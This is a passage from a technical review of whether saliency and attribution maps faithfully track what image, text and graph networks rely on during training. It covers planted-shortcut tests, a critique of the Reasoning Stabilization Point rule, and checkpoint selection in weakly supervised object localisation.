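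Another of their experiments shows that a network's units can become much harder to interpret while its saliency maps stay the same, so such findings can't settle whether attributions improve. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of a trained layer, replacing each channel with a mixture of all of them. The number of different concepts that the units detected fell by 80%, but the predictions didn't change, because the rest of the network can undo the rotation. Since the network still computes the same function of the image, the input gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP must give the same attributions. Grad-CAM at that layer must too, because rotating both the activation grids and their weights leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

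## Do attributions follow what the model comes to rely on?

Jia and colleagues could not tell whether their maps became more faithful, because nobody knew which pixels the networks were using at each epoch. If a saliency map looks the same at epoch 10 and epoch 20, the network may still rely on the same pixels, or it may have switched to others without the map showing the change. Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting a feature that the network has to use. Zhou and colleagues did this and followed the attributions through training. The attributions consistently tracked the network's reliance on the planted feature in only one combination of explainer and feature.

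### Planting a feature that the network must use

A network may not use a feature that was added to match the label, so adding one isn't enough to test whether attributions are correct. Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the class perfectly and assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify accurately from either the background alone or the animal alone. A map that highlighted the dog might therefore have been correct.

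Their own procedure first makes the rest of the image useless. They take photographs of two similar bird species, such as common terns and Forster's terns, and reassign the labels at random. Each photograph keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one. On new photographs, a network that looks only at the birds can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r).$$

In the main experiments $r=0.5$, so this ceiling is 50%, the same as guessing.

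Next they alter every photograph whose new label is positive, and no others. They use five alterations: a watermark ("IMG" and four random digits), blurring towards the edges, a darkened centre, a vertical stripe of shifted colours and a vertical stripe of random pixels. Then they train a ResNet-34 from random weights. If the model beats the ceiling on new photographs, it must be detecting the alteration, since nothing else in the image carries information about the label.

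A network could also beat the ceiling by luck. The probability of classifying at least a share $p$ of $N$ test images correctly without using the alteration is at most

$$\sum_{n\ge pN}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

Each pair of species has 200 test photographs. A network that hasn't found the mark can expect at most 50% accuracy, so its chance of reaching 60% by luck is about 0.3%, and its chance of reaching 65% is below 0.01%. So researchers can be fairly sure that a network has found the mark long before training ends.

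A network can call an image negative because it has no watermark, and a correct map may then highlight the place where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as correct any pixel that one of the possible alterations could have changed, and they use the same region for marked and unmarked images.

### Attribution share as accuracy rises

Let $F$ be this region and $s_i$ the attribution of pixel $i$ among the $D$ pixels of the image. The share of attribution that falls on the region is

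$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}.$$

A network with near-perfect accuracy relies almost entirely on the region, so the region's share of the attribution should be close to 1. A map of random scores would give the region a share equal to the fraction of the image it covers.

A simplified case gives a rough idea of how the share should change during training. Suppose the network responds to the mark in a fraction $q$ of the images and guesses in the rest, so its accuracy is $0.5+q/2$. Suppose also that the region covers 10% of the image, and that a perfect explainer puts all its attribution in the region when the network responds to the mark and 10% there when it guesses. The average share is then $q+0.1(1-q)$.

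| Accuracy | Images in which the network responds to the mark | Ideal attribution share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

Real networks may not behave so neatly, and accuracy alone doesn't establish that the correct share is 75%. But the share should rise a lot.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random alteration. At intermediate epochs, they computed the share with five explainers: the input gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME (which fits a linear model to the effects of hiding patches of the image) and SHAP. With SHAP and the watermark, the share rose consistently as test accuracy rose. For the other explainers and alterations, the trend was very mild or noisy.

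A flat curve like this would be ambiguous on ordinary photographs, but here the rise in accuracy shows that the network relied more and more on the altered region, so the explainer must be at fault. The same problem could affect the plausibility curves of Jia and colleagues, because an explainer that barely registers a change this large could also miss a smaller change in how a network recognises birds.

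The maps were also poor at the end of training. About 70 of the 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, but no explainer consistently reached a share near 1 on them. SHAP did best, averaging a share of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40% there, so SHAP closed only about half the gap between a random map and a perfect one. The explainers often did better on images with a watermark than on images without one. In a separate experiment on finished networks, however, even SHAP's share with the watermark grew with the size of the lettering, although every network had the same reason to rely on the mark.

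Real labels are not random, so a network can usually combine a shortcut with genuine evidence. Zhou and colleagues extend the test to this case by raising $r$. If the Shapley value divides the credit for a network's accuracy $p$ between the altered region and the rest of the image, the region's part is at least

$$\frac{2p-r-0.5}{2p-1}.$$

With $r=0.8$, this minimum is 0.57 at an accuracy of 85% and 0.70 at 100%. Among 120 finished networks with different values of $r$, SHAP's share for the watermark fell as the birds became more informative, as it should. Its share for the other alterations showed no such trend, even though SHAP approximates Shapley values.

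Attention weights, which some researchers use to explain text models, failed a similar test. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The models were over 97% accurate, so they must have been using the articles. Yet across eleven runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

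### Shortcuts of different strengths

Other researchers have varied how much networks rely on a shortcut by training separate networks on data that contain more or less of it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to tell zebras from horses, each with a different proportion of watermarked images. It measures reliance without an explainer by comparing accuracy on test images with and without the watermark, and it measures attribution by ranking the watermark among twelve segments of the image.

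When 25% of the images had the watermark, its average rank was about 2.3, while the difference in accuracy was only 3.6 percentage points. With the strongest shortcut, the difference reached 50 points because the network relied only on the watermark, yet the rank improved only to about 1.5. The ranking therefore revealed the shortcut when accuracy barely did, but changed little as reliance grew further. Since no segment can rank higher than first, any such ranking levels off once the shortcut is near the top. A similar curve over epochs could suggest that a network had stopped changing when its reliance on the shortcut was still growing.

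*Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a closer match for explanations that score concepts instead of pixels. As a planted shortcut became more common in the training data, networks became less accurate on clean images. The paper's own method also gave less total attribution to real concepts, and this total correlated with clean accuracy at 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. TCAV, an established method, showed no significant correlation on either dataset (0.27 and −0.42). Explanation methods evidently differ a lot in how well they track what a network relies on. But both studies compare finished networks, which may differ more than neighbouring checkpoints of one run.

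### Explanation drift and the Reasoning Stabilization Point

Most training runs contain no planted feature, but researchers can still measure explanation drift. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* uses this drift in a rule for deciding when a network's reasoning has settled.

Let $\tilde E_t(x)$ be the attributions of the words in text $x$ after epoch $t$, without their signs and rescaled to sum to 1. The drift for one text, and its average over a fixed probe set $P$, are

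$$d_t(x)=1-\rho\big(\tilde E_t(x),\tilde E_{t-1}(x)\big),\qquad D_t=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}d_t(x).$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the words by importance. Drift is 0 if the order stays the same and about 1 if the new order is unrelated to the old one. Because the attributions are unsigned, a word that switches from supporting a label to opposing it equally strongly adds nothing to the drift.

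The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch at which the average drift over a window of $w$ epochs is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, the median drift of the whole run:

$$\mathrm{RSP}=\min\Big\{t:\frac1w\sum_{k=0}^{w-1}D_{t+k}\le\tau\Big\},\qquad \tau=\mathrm{median}(D_2,\dots,D_T).$$

The paper's author tested the rule on two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, using two tasks. In SST-2, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and in QNLI, it judges whether a sentence answers a question. Training lasted five epochs, with three random seeds per setting. The probe set had 500 validation examples, and the window was two epochs. The explainer was gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient for each word by the numbers that represent the word in the network. The author then repeated the experiments with shortcut words planted in the training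 data. The table gives validation accuracies in per cent, averaged over the seeds.

| Model and task | Epoch 3 | Peak | Epoch 3, planted words | Peak, planted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.21 | 91.21 | 88.03 | 89.87 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.08 | 88.91 | 83.51 | 84.56 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 91.40 | 92.09 | 89.68 | 90.63 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.16 | 91.39 | 88.55 | 88.82 |

The stabilisation point was epoch 3.0 in all eight settings, and accuracy at that point was 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points below its peak. The paper presents this as evidence that attributions settle early, by the time accuracy levels off.

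### Why the answer was always epoch 3

The agreement between the eight settings looks impressive, but the rule produces it by itself. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. Suppose that they fall steadily. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so

$$\tau=\frac{D_3+D_4}{2}.$$

The window that starts at epoch 2 averages $(D_2+D_3)/2$, which is above the threshold because $D_2$ is greater than $D_4$. The window that starts at epoch 3 averages $(D_3+D_4)/2$, which is exactly the threshold, so it passes. Every steadily falling curve therefore gives epoch 3, however fast it falls. Two invented runs illustrate this.

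| Run | $D_2$ | $D_3$ | $D_4$ | $D_5$ | Threshold | Average from epoch 2 | Average from epoch 3 | RSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles quickly | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 3 |
| Hardly settles | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.585 | 0.595 | 0.585 | 3 |

In the second run the attributions change almost as much in the last epoch as in the first, but the rule still places stabilisation at epoch 3. It gives epoch 3 whenever $D_2$ is the largest of the four values and $D_3$ is not the smallest, even if the curve doesn't fall steadily.

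The result also depends on how the point is defined. The paper's text defines it as the epoch after which drift stays below the threshold for $w$ consecutive epochs, but its formula only requires the average drift to be no higher than the threshold. On a steadily falling curve, $D_3$ is above the threshold and only $D_4$ and $D_5$ are below it, so the definition in the text gives epoch 4.

In longer runs, the rule picks an epoch near the middle. If drift falls steadily over 50 epochs, the stabilisation point is epoch 26, but if the same run had stopped after five epochs, it would have been epoch 3. The stabilisation point therefore depends on how long training continues afterwards, so it can't be a property of the network at that epoch.

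The remaining evidence is that the drift curve dropped early in these runs and that accuracy at epoch 3 of 5 was close to its peak. A threshold that doesn't depend on the run would make the stabilisation point informative. One candidate is the typical difference between the attributions of two networks trained with different seeds.

Even with a better threshold, low drift would show only that attributions had settled, and unfaithful attributions can settle too. Guided backpropagation, for example, hardly responds to a network's weights, so it would show low drift in almost any run. Drift also depends on how far the weights move in each epoch. Many training schedules reduce the step size towards zero, which lowers drift whatever the network has learned.

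*COSE* (2023) assumes, by contrast, that saliency maps should change as a network learns. It compares maps from the first epoch onwards using a standard measure of image similarity, and treats maps that stay the same while test accuracy rises as a fault in the explainer. A stable map is a good sign if the network has stopped changing and a bad sign if it has not, and drift alone doesn't show which is the case. A map that changes isn't necessarily faithful either, since the change may be noise.

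### Planted words in a text classifier

The runs with shortcut words in *Reasoning Stabilization Point* are more informative than the stabilisation point itself. In the training data, the author put a made-up marker word in front of 80% of the examples, with a different marker for each label. The validation examples had no markers. On 200 training examples with markers, the author then tracked the average share of attribution that went to the marker:

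$$M_t=\frac{1}{|P_s|}\sum_{x\in P_s}\tilde E_t(x)_{s(x)},$$

where $P_s$ is this set of examples and $s(x)$ is the position of the marker in text $x$. In the curves for a representative seed, the share rose and peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed high. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a shortcut. The share of attribution on the marker revealed one, at least to a researcher who already knew which word to track.

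Attributions stabilised at epoch 3 both with and without markers, so the stabilisation point did not help detect the shortcut. Drift measures how much attributions change but not which words they move to, so attributions can stabilise on a shortcut as well as on good evidence.

The labels in this experiment were the real ones, so these models, unlike Zhou and colleagues' networks, could have ignored the markers. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that rules this out by planting shortcut words, verifying that the trained model uses them, and only then checking whether an explainer ranks them near the top. The accuracies in the table give some indirect evidence that the models here used the markers. Peak accuracy on the clean validation examples was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower when the training data had markers, as one would expect if the models had come to depend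 on a cue that was now missing.

Researchers could check this directly by swapping the marker for the opposite one at every epoch and measuring how far the output moves. If $x'$ is the text with the swapped marker, the average of $|f_t(x)-f_t(x')|$ measures reliance without an explainer and could be plotted beside $M_t$. This would help to interpret a fall in $M_t$ after its peak, which may occur because the model has come to rely on better evidence or because saturation has shrunk the gradient.

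*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) tries to detect, without using attributions, when a network adopts a shortcut. The networks are trained on handwritten digits in which every even digit has a small white patch in one corner. The method estimates the mutual information between the image and the network's internal representation during training, which is roughly how much of the image's content the representation retains. When the patch fully reveals the answer, the mutual information drops as the network comes to rely on the patch. A saliency map then serves as a visual check that the network has learned the patch. The drop was much smaller when the patch was only partly reliable, as real shortcuts usually are, so the method works less well on the kind of shortcut researchers most need to detect.

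### Language models without a planted cause

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* tracks mistakes that arose naturally in Olmo-3-7B-Think. The researchers collected cases in which an early checkpoint, 1,000 steps into supervised fine-tuning, had failed to follow an instruction such as "use no commas". In each case they identified the first wrong token (a word or part of a word) and a better alternative, then scored each input token by its contribution to the difference between the two tokens' logits. A positive score means that the input token pushed the model towards the mistake.

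Scores for the request and the partial answer fell most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. The preference for the wrong token weakened at about the same times. The authors conclude that training corrects failures through systematic shifts in attribution.

However, the way the authors selected cases would produce some of this pattern anyway. They chose cases in which the checkpoint at step 1,000 clearly preferred the wrong token. Some of these preferences would have been accidents of that checkpoint and would have weakened at almost any other, which exaggerates the change in the first interval. Collecting failures at a later checkpoint and tracing them backwards would show how much of the early shift comes from the selection.

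The authors also found that masking about two of the highest-scored tokens was enough, on average, to change a model's incorrect prediction. This is evidence of faithfulness, and running the same test at every checkpoint would show whether faithfulness changes during training.

### Faithfulness over training in graph networks

Researchers have measured the faithfulness of explanations for graph neural networks at several checkpoints of the same run. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. The network makes a prediction about each node by combining information from the node's neighbours, and an explanation scores the edges by how much they mattered to that prediction.

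Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, treat an explanation as a simple function $p$ that should predict how the network's output $F$ responds to small random changes $\epsilon$ in the graph $x$. Its unfaithfulness, a version of Yeh and colleagues' infidelity, is the average squared error of these predictions:

$$\Delta=\mathbb E_\epsilon\Big[\big(p(x)-p(x-\epsilon)\big)-\big(F(x)-F(x-\epsilon)\big)\Big]^2 .$$

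They computed it at checkpoints saved during training on Cora, a citation network, and on BA-Shapes, an artificial graph that contains small house-shaped groups of nodes. On BA-Shapes they also measured how well the explanations picked out the edges of the houses, which a person would expect the model to use.

As the networks became more accurate, the input gradient, integrated gradients and two other methods agreed better with the house edges, but every explainer became less faithful on both graphs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a barely trained network behaves almost like a linear function, which is easy to describe, and becomes harder to describe as it learns.

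GNNExplainer (in a version that gives edges graded weights) and PGExplainer search for a small part of the graph that supports the prediction. Unlike the gradient methods, both found the right edges even early in training, when the network still performed poorly. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the explainers, like guided backpropagation, respond too little to the network. The network may instead have already been using those edges, but not yet well. An experiment with a planted feature could show which explanation is right.

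Neither trend is certain. Before computing agreement with the house edges, Wang and colleagues set every gradient score below 0.001 to zero, because tiny values had caused numerical errors. If gradients were smaller early in training, this cutoff would have removed more of the early scores and moved agreement closer to chance. They applied the cutoff to all four methods whose agreement rose with accuracy, but not to GNNExplainer or PGExplainer.

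The fall in faithfulness may also have another explanation, because $\Delta$ depends on the scale of the network's output, which also affects other comparisons between checkpoints. If a network's logits triple during training and the explanation triples with them, the explanation is as good as before in relative terms, but $\Delta$ is nine times as large. Dividing $\Delta$ by the average squared change in the output, $\mathbb E_\epsilon[(F(x)-F(x-\epsilon))^2]$, would remove this effect and show whether the networks had become harder to explain.

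Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, found the opposite trend with a form of deletion test. They trained simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding. The robots could not sense one another and had to exchange messages through a graph network. An explanation $G_S$ is the part of the communication graph $G$ that supposedly mattered. The test removes this part, then keeps only this part, and compares the resulting changes in the robots' actions:

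$$\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta=\big|F(G)-F(G\setminus G_S)\big|-\big|F(G)-F(G_S)\big| .$$

A high value is good. It means that removing the explanation changes the actions a lot, while keeping only the explanation changes them little.

For a team of three robots, they computed this score early, halfway through and late in training. (These checkpoints are at 10%, 50% and 90% of training in their text, but at 20%, 50% and 80% in their figure and table.) The scores of GNNExplainer and of an explainer based on attention weights improved over training. The score of GraphMask, which either keeps an edge or drops it entirely, did not. With ordinary training, the success rate was 22% at the early checkpoint and 97% at both later ones. Fidelity and performance therefore rose together between the first two checkpoints, but the success rate can't explain any improvement in fidelity between the last two, because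 it stayed the same.

This score also depends on scale. Robots that have not yet learned to use messages will act much the same whichever messages they receive, so both terms of the formula are close to zero and no explainer can score well. As the robots learn to rely on messages, a partly correct explanation scores higher even if it identifies the important messages no better than before. An increase in the network's responsiveness could therefore make explanations look worse on Wang and colleagues' measure and better on Kailas and colleagues'. As with images, subtracting the score of a random part of the same size would help to separate explanation quality from responsiveness.

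## Why can saliency maps locate objects best before accuracy peaks?

In weakly supervised object localisation, researchers train a classifier only on labels such as "common tern", which name the object in an image but don't give its position, and then use the classifier's saliency map to find the object. They mainly want to avoid the expense of drawing boxes by hand, and are less interested in how the classifier makes its decisions. But they have also plotted localisation accuracy over training, and in some cases it peaks long before classification accuracy. Localisation accuracy measures plausibility, so its decline after the peak doesn't show whether the maps have also become less faithful.

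### From a class label to a box

The standard explainer in this field is the class activation map (CAM). It needs a network that averages its last convolutional layer over all positions before it computes the class scores. Let $g_d(i,j)$ be the activation of channel $d$ at position $(i,j)$ of an $H\times W$ grid, and $W_{cd}$ the weight that links this channel to class $c$. The map $M_c$ and the class score $h_c$ are

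$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_d W_{cd}\,g_d(i,j),\qquad h_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}M_c(i,j).$$

The score is the average of the map. On such a network, Grad-CAM gives the same map, scaled by a constant and with negative values set to zero.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, turn the map into a box by rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, keeping the positions at or above a threshold $\tau$, and drawing the tightest box around the largest connected patch. They count a box as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least 0.5, where overlap is the ratio of shared area to combined area that Bau and colleagues used for units. Their measure, MaxBoxAcc, is the percentage of correct boxes at the threshold that works best for the whole dataset. They always use the map for the true class, even if the network predicts another one, so the score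 can't rise merely because more predictions are right.

This measure penalises maps that cover only part of an object. If a bird's box is 200 by 100 pixels and the map highlights only the bird's 60 by 50 head, the overlap is 3,000/20,000, or 0.15, and the map's box counts as wrong. The AUC that Jia and colleagues used would be about 0.58 for the same map, slightly better than chance.

Scores also need a baseline, because photographers tend to put the bird in the middle. A blurred spot at the centre of every image, with no network, scores 59.7% on the bird dataset CUB-200-2011 (CUB). When Choe and colleagues tried random training settings on CUB, about two thirds of the networks scored lower.

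### Localisation accuracy over a training run

Choe and colleagues tracked how well CAM and five later methods, most of which try to make the network use more of the object, localised objects during training. They fine-tuned three architectures on CUB for 50 epochs, and on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of OpenImages for 10. In most cases localisation improved as training went on. In some, such as CAM on OpenImages and SPG on CUB, it peaked early, and they conclude that classification training hurt localisation in those cases.

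The checkpoints with the best localisation were sometimes poor classifiers. With CAM and a VGG network on CUB, the chosen checkpoint located 71.1% of the birds but identified the species of only 26.8%. With Hide-and-Seek, which hides random patches of the training images, the same architecture reached 76.2% for localisation and 70.9% for classification. Choe and colleagues also chose the learning rate and other settings for localisation, so the choice of epoch may not be the only reason for the low accuracy.

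Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) show a clearer case in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They trained a network on CUB and measured how much CAM boxes overlapped annotated boxes on validation images. Localisation improved for the first few epochs, then declined and levelled off, while classification accuracy peaked near the end of training. They call this pattern typical, although their curves are examples and not averages over many runs.

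Jia and colleagues also trained for 50 epochs on CUB, but their maps matched the birds' bounding boxes better as accuracy rose. They used different explanation methods, scored the ranking of pixels instead of the extent of a box, and explained the predicted class instead of the true one. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Computing both measures on one run, always for the true class, would help narrow down the cause.

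In a note added after their paper was accepted, Choe and colleagues attribute the early peak to noise, because localisation fluctuates a lot in the early epochs, and advise researchers to use the final checkpoint. But they had chosen checkpoints on one set of images and tested them on another, so a lucky draw of validation images can't alone explain a high test score. A checkpoint may really be good at locating birds, but only because of chance variation in that training run, in which case the peak would not recur at the same epoch with another random seed.

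Their results on OpenImages give a rough idea of how much the advice lowers localization scores, because they scored both kinds of checkpoint there by the same measure, the area under the pixel precision–recall curve. Averaged over the three architectures, moving from the best checkpoint to the last changed the six methods' scores by between −2.1 and +0.9 points, and CAM's score rose. The final checkpoints did not do much worse, which suggests that early peaks on this dataset were not both large and dependable.

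### How much the choice of checkpoint matters

Murtaza and colleagues report a gap that looks far larger. For CAM on CUB, selecting the model by validation accuracy gave a test localisation of 29.37%, while selecting it with annotated boxes gave 70.40%. On ILSVRC, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 46.83% and 64.06%.

Most of this gap seems to come from how the threshold was chosen. For models chosen by accuracy, the threshold appears to come from Otsu's method, which splits each map's values into two groups that are as uniform as possible and uses no annotation. For models chosen by boxes, it was the threshold that worked best on the test boxes. The supplementary results include a fairer comparison, in which the models chosen by accuracy also seem to get the best threshold.

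| CAM model chosen by | Threshold | CUB | ILSVRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | Automatic | 29.37 | 46.83 |
| Classification accuracy | Best on test boxes | 66.98 | 61.48 |
| Annotated boxes | Best on test boxes | 70.40 | 64.06 |

With the same kind of threshold, the gap shrinks from 41.0 points to 3.4 on CUB and from 17.2 to 2.6 on ILSVRC. These smaller gaps are not due to the epoch alone, because Murtaza and colleagues used the same criterion to choose both the epoch and one of 180 combinations of learning rate and other settings. On CUB, the average overlap between predicted and annotated boxes hardly differed (55.5% against 56.7%).

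The choice mattered more for some of the seven other methods they tested. The gap ranged from 1.4 to 12.4 points on CUB and from 1.0 to 10.4 on ILSVRC. The largest gap was for SAT, a method for transformer networks. SAT located 79.7% of the birds when they chose the model by accuracy and 92.1% when they chose it using boxes.

*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) shows how much the threshold matters on radar images of a single object. A threshold at 45% of the map's maximum gave a good box, 30% included too much background, and higher values cut off part of the object. The best value also varied from image to image.

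In *PixelCAM*, Guichemerre, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) study tissue images from cancer patients and call the mismatch between the two peaks "asynchronous convergence". They train a second model on regions marked by a first model's maps, and compare two ways of choosing the first model's checkpoint. The table gives the second model's localisation score.

| Method and tissue | First model chosen by accuracy | First model chosen by localisation |
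|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, colon | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| LayerCAM, breast | 67.5 | 66.2 |
| SAT, colon | 75.5 | 79.1 |
| SAT, breast | 35.6 | 51.2 |

Choosing by localisation helped in three of the four cases. For LayerCAM, Guichemerre and colleagues note that the checkpoint with better localisation marked more of the cancerous tissue but also more healthy tissue, which gave the second model wrong examples to learn from. Chance could also easily have decided between neighbouring checkpoints on the colon images, because the selection relied on only six annotated images and training lasted 1,000 epochs.

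### Pseudo-boxes as a substitute for annotation

Choosing a checkpoint by localisation requires bounding boxes, which weakly supervised methods are meant to do without. Murtaza and colleagues therefore generate approximate boxes, called pseudo-boxes, for the validation images.

The comparison covers three sources of candidate regions. Selective Search merges neighbouring patches of similar appearance and needs no training. A region proposal network has learned from annotated boxes in other datasets to find objects of any kind. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, produces a heat map for the name of the class, and an automatic threshold turns the map into a box around the largest region.

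Selective Search and the region proposal network generate many boxes for each image. Murtaza and colleagues keep the top 20% by score, discard those that don't contain the peak of a trained classifier's CAM, and choose the remaining box with the strongest classifier response. They do this once, before the training runs they want to compare.

The next table gives the results for CAM on CUB. In the third column, the boxes were used to choose only the model, and the threshold came from the test annotations. In the last column, the boxes were used to choose both the model and the threshold.

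| Source of validation boxes | Mean overlap with real boxes | Localisation, boxes choose model | Localisation, boxes choose model and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 100% | 70.40 | 69.20 |
| Region proposal network | 71.2% | 70.40 | 68.93 |
| CLIP | 68.8% | 69.76 | 67.98 |
| Selective Search | 40.0% | 61.20 | 22.79 |

Boxes from the region proposal network and CLIP worked almost as well as real ones. Using the Selective Search boxes led to a passable model but a useless threshold, probably because boxes that rank the candidate models in roughly the right order are enough for choosing a model, but the threshold also depends on the boxes being about the right size. Murtaza and colleagues also randomly distorted real boxes at ten levels of severity and found that even very noisy boxes led to similar epochs and to models that located birds about equally well.

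Averaging over 1,000 validation images largely cancels random errors in the pseudo-boxes, but not systematic ones. If the pseudo-boxes consistently covered only the head, they would favour checkpoints whose maps do the same. CLIP's boxes also come from a heat map, and in one of the training curves the CAM boxes agreed better with CLIP's boxes than with the annotators'. The region proposal network avoids this problem, but only because people annotated its training data.

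In *Learning Consistency from High-quality Pseudo-labels for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Sun and Zhu (2022) relied more heavily on pseudo-boxes, using them to train a separate localisation network. The boxes came from a classifier that was still training, and they shifted so much between iterations that Sun and Zhu had to generate them with a running average of the classifier's weights. In a second stage, they retrained the localisation network on its own predicted boxes. This failed with all 5,994 boxes, but when they kept only the 1,778 whose contents the classifier recognised with over 90% confidence, localisation on CUB rose from 87.1% to 94.4%. So boxes that are good enough for comparing checkpoints may be too poor for training.

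Anyone who only wants to find objects and has a few annotated bounding boxes can train on them directly. With five annotated images per species, Choe and colleagues' simple localisation network averaged 92.0% on CUB over three architectures, against 70.8% for the best weakly supervised methods. But such a network doesn't show what a classifier relies on, so it can't replace a saliency map as an explanation.

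### Why a map might narrow

The usual explanation for poor localisation is that a classifier needs only the most distinctive part of an object. To distinguish 200 bird species, a network may need head colour and beak shape but get little from a plain brown wing. As it learns this, its saliency map could shrink from the whole bird to the head.

Choe and colleagues prove a related result. Let $p(Y\mid m)$ be the probability that an image belongs to class $Y$ when a patch of it shows $m$, and suppose that the map equals this probability exactly. Some threshold then separates the object from the background only if

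$$p(Y\mid m_{\text{object}})\ \ge\ p(Y\mid m_{\text{background}})$$

for every kind of object patch and every kind of background patch. Their example is a duck on a lake. Photographs of ducks show a lot of water and few feet, so water can be better evidence of a duck than its feet are, and even a perfect map would then fail to outline it.

Every image in CUB contains a bird, so a wing that many species share is hardly better evidence of a particular species than the sky. As a classifier approaches the true probabilities, its scores for the wing and the sky should become more alike, so better classification could directly cause worse localisation. The peak may come so early because Choe and colleagues began with weights trained on ImageNet, where any bird-like feature helps to tell a bird from a car. The first maps on CUB may cover whole birds because the network still relies on all these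 features. Training from random weights would test this explanation.

A narrower saliency map doesn't necessarily ruin the bounding box if the threshold can adapt. In a made-up example, a bird's box fills 40% of the image, and its head fills 15% of that box.

| Checkpoint | Map value on head | On rest of bird | On background | Overlap at threshold 0.5 | Overlap at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
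| Early | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Late | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

At the middle checkpoint, a fixed threshold finds only the head, while a threshold of 0.2 still recovers the whole bird. Every threshold fails only when the body fades to the level of the background. The results for CAM on CUB would fit the middle row. Models chosen by accuracy did badly with an automatic threshold, but with the best threshold they did nearly as well as models chosen by boxes. However, Murtaza and colleagues don't give automatic-threshold results for the models chosen by boxes, so it isn't clear that those models had broader maps.

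They also found that the peak of a fully trained classifier's map fell inside the annotated box in 98.7% of CUB validation images. This suggests that the maps stay on the bird, so the problem is more likely to be their extent than their position.

Shaharabany and Wolf (2021), in *Learning a Weight Map for Weakly-Supervised Localization*, show a map narrowing from epoch to epoch. They train a classifier $f$, freeze it, and then train a second network $g$ that produces a mask for each image $I$. The mask has to leave the classifier's output almost unchanged while covering as little as possible:

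$$\min_g\; D\big(f(I),\,f(I\odot g(I))\big)+\lambda\,\|g(I)\|_1 .$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. After one epoch, the mask roughly covers the bird. A few epochs later it follows the bird's outline closely, and later still it breaks up into patches over the parts that distinguish the species.

They stop before this happens, using a score that needs no annotation. For each validation image, they draw a box around the largest region of the mask and compute the share of the mask's total weight inside it. They keep the epoch with the highest average share. When the mask breaks into a head and a tail, the box contains only one of them and the share falls. On CUB, the chosen masks located 82.9% of the birds. However, the score doesn't penalize a mask that covers the whole image or only the head, since its share is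 also 100%.

This experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it seems. The classifier doesn't change while the mask narrows, and the mask narrows because of a penalty on its size. Without the penalty, it spread over most of the image. The experiment shows that a trained classifier can give nearly the same output from a few parts of the bird, but not that a classifier's own CAM shrinks as accuracy rises.

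Results from methods designed to prevent narrowing also cast some doubt on it as the main cause. Hide-and-Seek and two methods that erase the strongest activations during training are meant to make a network use more of the object. Choe and colleagues found that such methods can spread the map over more of the object, but the boxes were not reliably better when each method used its best threshold. Compared with CAM, the three methods changed average localisation by −0.6 to +2.0 points on CUB and by −1.4 to −0.1 points on ImageNet.

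One checkpoint can be good at both localisation and classification. *TeD-Loc* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) scores each patch of the image as object or background, then classifies the image from an average that gives object patches more weight. The checkpoint chosen for localisation located 98.7% of the CUB birds and named the species correctly for 93.0%. But the method builds on a large pretrained network and learns from pseudo-labels that mark object and background, so it isn't a classifier trained on class labels alone. Without a step that makes the numerical codes for similar class names more distinct, classification fell to 56.0% while localisation stayed at 97.7%. A network can evidently locate nearly all the birds and still misidentify many of them.

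### Is the narrower map more faithful?

If a classifier relies on the bird's head, a map that correctly highlights the head will score poorly on localisation accuracy. Petsiuk and colleagues raised this objection to box annotations. In that case, choosing an early checkpoint because its maps cover the whole bird could give a less accurate network whose maps are no more faithful.

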